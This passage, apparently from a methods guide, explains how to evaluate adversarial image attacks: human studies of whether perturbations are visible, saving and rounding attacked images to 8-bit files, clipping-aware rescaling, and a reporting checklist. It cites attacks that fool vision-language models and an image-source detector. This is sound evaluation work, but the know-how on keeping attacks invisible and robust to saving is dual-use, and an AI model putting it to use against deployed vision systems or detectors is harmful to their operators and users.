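Most human studies test the simpler question of whether a viewer can tell that someone has altered an image. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran the largest recent one for ordinary ℓ∞ budgets. They recruited 330 people online and showed each person 50 pictures of birds. These were ten photographs in five versions, one unaltered and the others attacked at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants saw examples first, then judged each picture separately.

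People almost always missed the change at 1/255. They noticed it more than half the time at 4/255 and more than 80% of the time at 8/255. The 80% should reflect real detection rather than a habit of answering "perturbed", which would have found every attacked picture (four fifths of the total). People rarely gave that answer at 1/255, so they probably rarely gave it for unaltered pictures either.

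Two smaller studies give different rates. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tested a method that alters photographs of faces so that image generators cannot learn a person's likeness. Volunteers tried to pick out the altered photograph in 30 pairs of original and altered faces for each budget. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested M-Attack-V2, an attack on vision-language models. Ten groups of participants sorted 50 images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean".

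The table gives the share of altered images that people identified:

| Study | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka (birds) | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (faces) | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* | not tested | 27% | 42% |

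The rows are not directly comparable. Someone guessing between two faces would be right half the time, so the 61% at 8/255 is slightly better than chance. The 35% at 4/255 is worse than chance, which suggests either a small sample or some cue that pointed people to the wrong photograph. In the bird study, participants saw several versions of the same photograph, which may have helped them recognise the noise.

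The 42% for M-Attack-V2 is hard to interpret without the rate at which people called clean images perturbed. If they also flagged 40% of the clean images, they could hardly see the attack. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) addresses this problem by showing its 50 participants a balanced mix of clean and perturbed images and correcting the detection rates for false alarms. For one size of perturbation, accuracy was 51%, where guessing would give 50%.

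How visible a perturbation is depends on the type of attack as well as the budget. In a second test of M-Attack-V2, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks at 16/255, and had to choose the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the images from AnyAttack, 54% from SSA-CWA and about 30% from each of the two versions of M-Attack. All 40 images were perturbed and everyone had to choose half, so these percentages rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one.

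An older estimate supports the same conclusion. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated from example images that a one-step sign attack became visible at an ℓ∞ size of about 15, and an L-BFGS attack only at about 100. The sign attack changes every pixel by the full amount, while L-BFGS makes a few large changes and many small ones. Both attacks became visible at about the same average change per pixel.

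No single budget therefore marks the limit of what people can see, and 8/255 is not a safe choice for an attack that must go unnoticed. An attacker may not need a budget that large. In tests by Redgrave and Czajka, a normally trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 73.7% of unaltered bird photographs but only 0.15% after an attack at 1/255, the budget at which people almost always missed the change. An attack this faint would gain very little from out-of-range values on most photographs.

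An evaluator who needs to claim that an attack is invisible should run a study with viewers. *Scooter* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) provides a protocol. Participants first pass a colour-blindness test and show that they understand the task. Each then rates 50 real and 50 attacked images on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real", plus six images that check attention. Participants do not necessarily see both versions of a photograph, which avoids one weakness of the bird study.

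A test of the protocol with 346 people covered six attacks that have no norm budget, such as attacks that recolour objects. Viewers could tell the images from real ones for all six. GPT-4o, tested as a cheaper substitute for people, consistently detected only four. These results do not apply to 8/255 noise, but the same protocol can be used to test it. Evaluators must show viewers the clipped, 8-bit images, and should count an attack as both successful and unseen only if those same files fool the model.

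## Checking the saved images and reporting the result

An attack usually ends with an array of decimal numbers in the computer's memory. To use it against a system that takes image files, an attacker has to save that array, and saving changes it. The evaluator should therefore score the model on the saved files, in this order:

1. Convert the attacked image back to ordinary pixel values if it was normalised. Record the share of values below 0 or above 1, then clip them.
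2. Multiply by 255 and round each value to the nearest whole number.
3. Save the result as a PNG file, which keeps every 8-bit value exactly.
4. Reload the file with the code that the real system uses to read images.
5. Subtract the original image from the reloaded one, compute the norm of the difference and compare it with the budget. Check the range of the reloaded values too.
6. Run the usual preprocessing and the model on the reloaded image, and count a success only if the model misclassifies it.

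An 8-bit file can't contain an out-of-range value, but the range check in step 5 still catches scaling mistakes. For example, if the code divides by 255 twice, the brightest pixel comes out at 0.004 instead of 1.

The file format matters because some formats change more than the last decimals. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the common ones. PNG and BMP store whole numbers without further loss, while JPEG also discards detail to save space. TIFF and OpenEXR can store decimals, but few AI systems use them that way. If a service recompresses uploads as JPEG, the evaluator should test that as a separate condition. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues attacked model confidence, JPEG compression at quality 50 shrank the range over which the attacker could move the confidence score by a quarter to two thirds.

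### Spending the whole budget

An evaluator sometimes needs a perturbation of an exact size, for instance to compare an attack with random noise of the same norm. As with the ℓ2 attacks described earlier, scaling the noise to size ε and then clipping the image leaves the perturbation smaller than ε. Scaling the noise up to compensate pushes more pixels to their limits, so clipping shrinks the perturbation again.

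The noise attacks in the Foolbox library originally found the right scale by trial, using a binary search. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, by Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge, computes it directly. For a direction δ, the method finds the scale η at which the clipped perturbation has size ε. Under ℓ2, with r_i for the room that pixel value i has in the direction of δ_i, the condition is

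Σ min(η²δ_i², r_i²) = ε²

As η² grows from zero, the sum increases linearly until a pixel reaches its limit. That pixel then contributes a fixed r_i², and the sum continues to increase linearly with a smaller slope. The algorithm sorts the values of η² at which pixels reach their limits, finds the linear segment where the sum reaches ε², and solves for η there.

Suppose x = (0.9, 0.5), the direction is (1, 1) and the ℓ2 budget is 0.5. The pixels can increase by 0.1 and 0.5 before they reach white. The first does so at η = 0.1, and after that the sum of squared changes is 0.01 + η². Setting this equal to the squared budget, 0.25, gives η² = 0.24, so η is about 0.49.

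| | Ordinary scaling, then clipping | Clipping-aware rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Scale η | 0.354 | 0.490 |
| Image after clipping | (1.000, 0.854) | (1.000, 0.990) |
| Realised perturbation | (0.100, 0.354) | (0.100, 0.490) |
| Realised ℓ2 size | 0.367 | 0.500 |

Ordinary scaling spends only 73% of the budget here.

Some budgets are too large for any η to reach. In this example, the change reaches 0.51 when both pixels are white, and raising η further doesn't increase it. The program printed in the paper would stop with an error at a budget of 0.6, so an evaluator who copies it should handle that case separately.

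The method also works for ℓ1, with absolute values in place of squares. It does not cover ℓ∞, where it would be little help because each pixel's change is limited separately.

Rescaling an ℓ2 perturbation that is too large gives the same image as the exact projection described earlier, but rescaling also enlarges a perturbation that is too small. This makes the comparison fair for noise, but it may push an adversarial image past the region where the model fails. In that case, the evaluator should test the image with and without rescaling and keep the version that fools the model.

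### What rounding does to an attack

Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful only if it works on the rounded image. When rounding undoes an attack, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time and testing again, and they report that this repair never failed. They also note that rounding rarely matters for the one-step attack at ε = 0.1, which moves pixels by about 25 levels out of 255.

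Without a repair step, the losses can be severe. Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, ran 20 public tools at their default settings and converted the results to whole numbers. Fourteen of the tools lost successes. The table shows five of the 20:

| Tool | Success before conversion | Success after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative attack of Kurakin and colleagues (ImageNet) | 100% | 100% |
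| L-BFGS (ImageNet) | 100% | 77% |
| DeepFool (ImageNet) | 100% | 23% |
| Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 (ImageNet) | 100% | 10% |
| MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues (MNIST) | 42% | 0% |

The tools attacked different models, so the rows can't be used to rank them. The pattern still makes sense, because the iterative attack moves pixels by whole levels, which leaves nothing to round. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, so a change of a fraction of a level can change the label. The 10% also shows how much the result depends on the repair step, which the default run evidently did not include.

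The verifier in the last row found a failing image for 42 of 100 digits, but none of the 42 images still failed after conversion to 8 bits. The verifier's guarantees still hold for image files, because the valid images it searches include 8-bit images. But the failing images it finds may have no equivalent that a file can store.

Rounding can also push a pixel past the budget. If the original is an 8-bit image and the ℓ∞ budget is a whole number of levels, such as 8/255, rounding to the nearest level can't do this. But the common MNIST budget of 0.3 is 76.5 levels, so a pixel that moves by the full amount ends up either 76 or 77 levels away, and 77 levels is 0.302. When Bu and colleagues changed the budget of the one-step attack from 0.3 to 76/255, its small loss from conversion (from 98.61% to 98.58%) disappeared.

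The code must also round to the nearest level instead of dropping the decimals. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. Of the images that Carlini and Wagner's attack produced against an Inception-v3 network, 24% still fooled it after rounding to the nearest level, compared with 89% after dropping the decimals. This is probably because dropping the decimals enlarges some of the changes. If the attack darkens a pixel by 0.2 of a level, rounding to the nearest level removes the change, but dropping the decimals makes the pixel a full level darker. If so, the 89% was measured on larger perturbations than the attack computed.

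Zhu and colleagues propose rounding each value up or down according to the gradient, which raised success to 99% in the same test. If that fails, their method moves selected values by one more level. The printed algorithm keeps these values between 0 and 255 but doesn't enforce the attack's budget, so anyone who uses it should recompute the norm afterwards.

### Rounding and the ℓ2 norm

Under ℓ2, rounding can make a perturbation larger or smaller. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, model the effect for a perturbation in a random direction. If most changes are large compared with one level, rounding adds an independent error to each of the d values, and the expected squared size grows by d/(12 · 255²). If most changes are smaller than half a level, rounding removes them. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the model gives roughly these sizes:

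| ℓ2 size before rounding | ℓ2 size after rounding |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.08 |

An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 1 would therefore exceed that budget by about 14% after saving. The evaluator can shrink the perturbation slightly and round again until the saved image is within the budget, then check that the attack still works.

*Walking on the Edge* also compares attacks with and without rounding. The results below use 1,000 ImageNet images, an Inception-v3 network and 100 gradient computations per image. DDN is a minimum-norm attack that adjusts the size of the perturbation as it runs. Boundary projection, the paper's attack, first finds a misclassified image and then moves along the decision boundary to shrink the perturbation.

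| Attack | Average ℓ2 size, unrounded | Average ℓ2 size, rounded | Success within size 1, unrounded | Success within size 1, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (ℓ2) | 1.11 | 1.85 | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 1.37 | 1.70 | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 0.28 | 0.43 | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 0.16 | 0.28 | 100% | 100% |

With no limit on perturbation size, every attack in the table succeeded on at least 95% of images, whether or not the pixel values were rounded. A reader who saw only those overall rates would conclude that rounding does no harm.

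The fall from 61% to 0% probably overstates the effect on PGD, because a run aimed at size 1 would end near 1.14 after rounding and just miss the cut-off. The two sets of runs may also have used different settings, since the one-step attack's average size is 3.02 without rounding and 9.18 with it, and rounding adds far too little to explain that difference. The comparison is good evidence that rounding matters for small perturbations on large images, but not a precise measure of the effect. On MNIST, where an image has only 784 values, PGD's average size barely changed, from 1.70 to 1.74.

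A minimum-norm attack finds much smaller perturbations if it rounds during the search. When boundary projection rounded only the finished image, the average perturbation size on ImageNet was 1.43. Rounding after every step reduced this to 0.32, because later steps could correct the rounding errors. Also adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it to 0.28. All three versions succeeded on every image.

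### Two audits of stored images

The check by Khanmohammadi and colleagues is a good model to follow. They attacked 1,000 questions with images for each of 12 combinations of model and test set. Each image had five attack objectives and two directions, raising or lowering the model's confidence, which makes 120,000 attacked images. They stored all of them as 8-bit images and measured them afterwards:

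| Check on the stored images | Result |
|---|---|
| Outside the pixel range | 0 |
| Beyond the budget of 8/255 | 0 |
| Identical to the original | 7,370 (6.1%) |
| Largest ℓ∞ change in each combination | exactly 8/255 |
| Average ℓ∞ change in each combination, identical images left out | 7.6/255 to 7.9/255 |

Of the 7,370 saved images that were identical to their originals, 328 were unchanged because the attack had found no usable perturbation and returned the original. In the other 7,042 cases, the attack returned a perturbation, but the net change vanished when the image was saved. That number is surprisingly high, because the attack moved pixels in steps of 2/255, or two whole levels, and a single step that large can't be rounded away. An evaluator who counts the unchanged files and finds this many should check whether the steps cancelled out.

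Khanmohammadi and colleagues kept the failed attacks in the results with the model's original confidence score, so leaving an image unchanged could not make the attack look stronger. They also regenerated the model's answer from each final image. In the main attack, 41 of 12,000 answers had changed, and they excluded those.

Storing the images also lets other researchers check the exact images that the attack produced. For three of the four models, they can't recreate those images by repeating the attack with the same random seed, because small differences in floating-point arithmetic change the result.

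Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution*, did the same for a tool that identifies which image generator made a picture. They attacked pictures with budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels so that the tool would no longer recognise their source. They saved every attacked picture as an 8-bit PNG and recomputed all the detection and similarity scores from the files. All 6,400 files were within their budgets.

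The smallest budget, 1/255, shows why this matters, because a saved value can then only stay the same or move by one level, and rounding could easily have undone the attack. The attack survived, and when the attacker knew everything about the tool, the tool's AUROC fell from 0.9999 to 0.31. (AUROC is the chance that the tool gives a higher score to a picture from the right generator than to another picture, so guessing gives 0.5.) The average squared difference that Wang and colleagues report implies that about 56% of the values in these files had moved by one level and the rest had not changed.

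### A short reporting form

The form below can accompany a results table. Its numbers are invented and describe a CIFAR-10 classifier that labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. The evaluator attacks those 9,000 images with PGD twice, once with clipping to the valid pixel range and once without it.

| Item | Main result (invented) | Unclipped run (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Security of a service that accepts image files | Sensitivity of the network as a function |
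| Budget | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞, 8/255 |
| Where the evaluator measures ε | On the 0-to-1 pixel scale, before normalisation, from saved files | On the same scale, from arrays in memory |
| How the attack enforces the range | Clips to [0,1] after every step | Does not enforce it |
| Realised ℓ∞ norm, average and largest | 7.99/255 and 8/255 | 8/255 and 8/255 |
| Average change per pixel value | 6.9/255 | 7.0/255 |
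| Pixel values at 0 or 1 | 3.4% (2.6% in the originals) | Not applicable |
| Pixel values outside the range | 0% | 2.9% |
| Files identical to the original | 12 | Not applicable |
| Success on arrays in memory | 4,509 of 9,000 (50.1%) | 4,527 of 9,000 (50.3%) |
| Success on saved files | 4,500 of 9,000 (50.0%) | 4,410 of 9,000 (49.0%) |
| Robust accuracy on saved files | 45.0% | Not reported |

The 50.0% in the main column is the result for the security claim. The 50.3% from the unclipped run goes in a separate column because it includes images that can't be saved exactly. Saving the unclipped images lowers their success rate to 49.0%, slightly below the main result, as expected when an attack has relied on pixel values that a file can't store. Evaluators who don't need the unclipped run can omit its column.

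The form includes the average change per pixel value because the ℓ∞ norm barely reflects the budget lost to clipping. A single pixel value that changes by the full 8/255 makes the norm 8/255, even if clipping has prevented most of the other changes. For an ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack, the realised norm already shows this loss.

The share of pixel values at a limit helps readers judge whether the pixel range mattered. Here the share was 3.4%, so the range restricted few values. On MNIST the share would be far higher, so readers would have more reason to ask how the attack enforced the range.

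### Common errors and how to spot them

Most of these errors leave a trace in the saved files or in the form:

| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| The attack clips normalised images at 0 and 1 | Attacked images look grey and flat, and clipping unaltered images the same way lowers accuracy |
| The attack applies ε on the normalised scale | The realised norm is far below the budget, for example about 2/255 instead of 8/255 |
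| The user left the toolkit's pixel limits unset | Arrays contain values below 0 or above 1, and success may fall after saving |
| The code converts to 8 bits without clipping first | Black specks appear in white areas, or white specks in black ones |
| The code drops decimals instead of rounding | Some pixels in unaltered images come back one level darker |
| The evaluator saved the images as JPEG | Unaltered images also change, and attacked ones may exceed the budget |
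| The code subtracts 8-bit images without converting them to signed numbers | The realised norm is close to 255, although the images look almost the same |
| The attack restarts from its own output, as in the case Fort found | The realised norm grows with the number of restarts |
| An ℓ1 attack projects onto the budget and then clips | The realised norm stays well below the budget although many pixels still have room |
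| The script scores the arrays and never reads the files | Replacing the saved files with the originals does not change the success rate |
| The script counts unchanged images as successes | Some successes have a realised norm of zero |

The subtraction error is easy to make in NumPy because its unsigned 8-bit integers can't be negative. Subtracting 255 from 250 gives 251 instead of −5.

Several of these signs appear only when unaltered images go through the same steps, so the evaluator should run a few hundred of them through the procedure before attacking any images. Every pixel should come back unchanged, and the model should give the same labels as before. If accuracy drops although the pixels match, the fault is in the loading or preprocessing code. A common cause is that libraries such as OpenCV load the colour channels in blue, green, red order, while most models expect red first.
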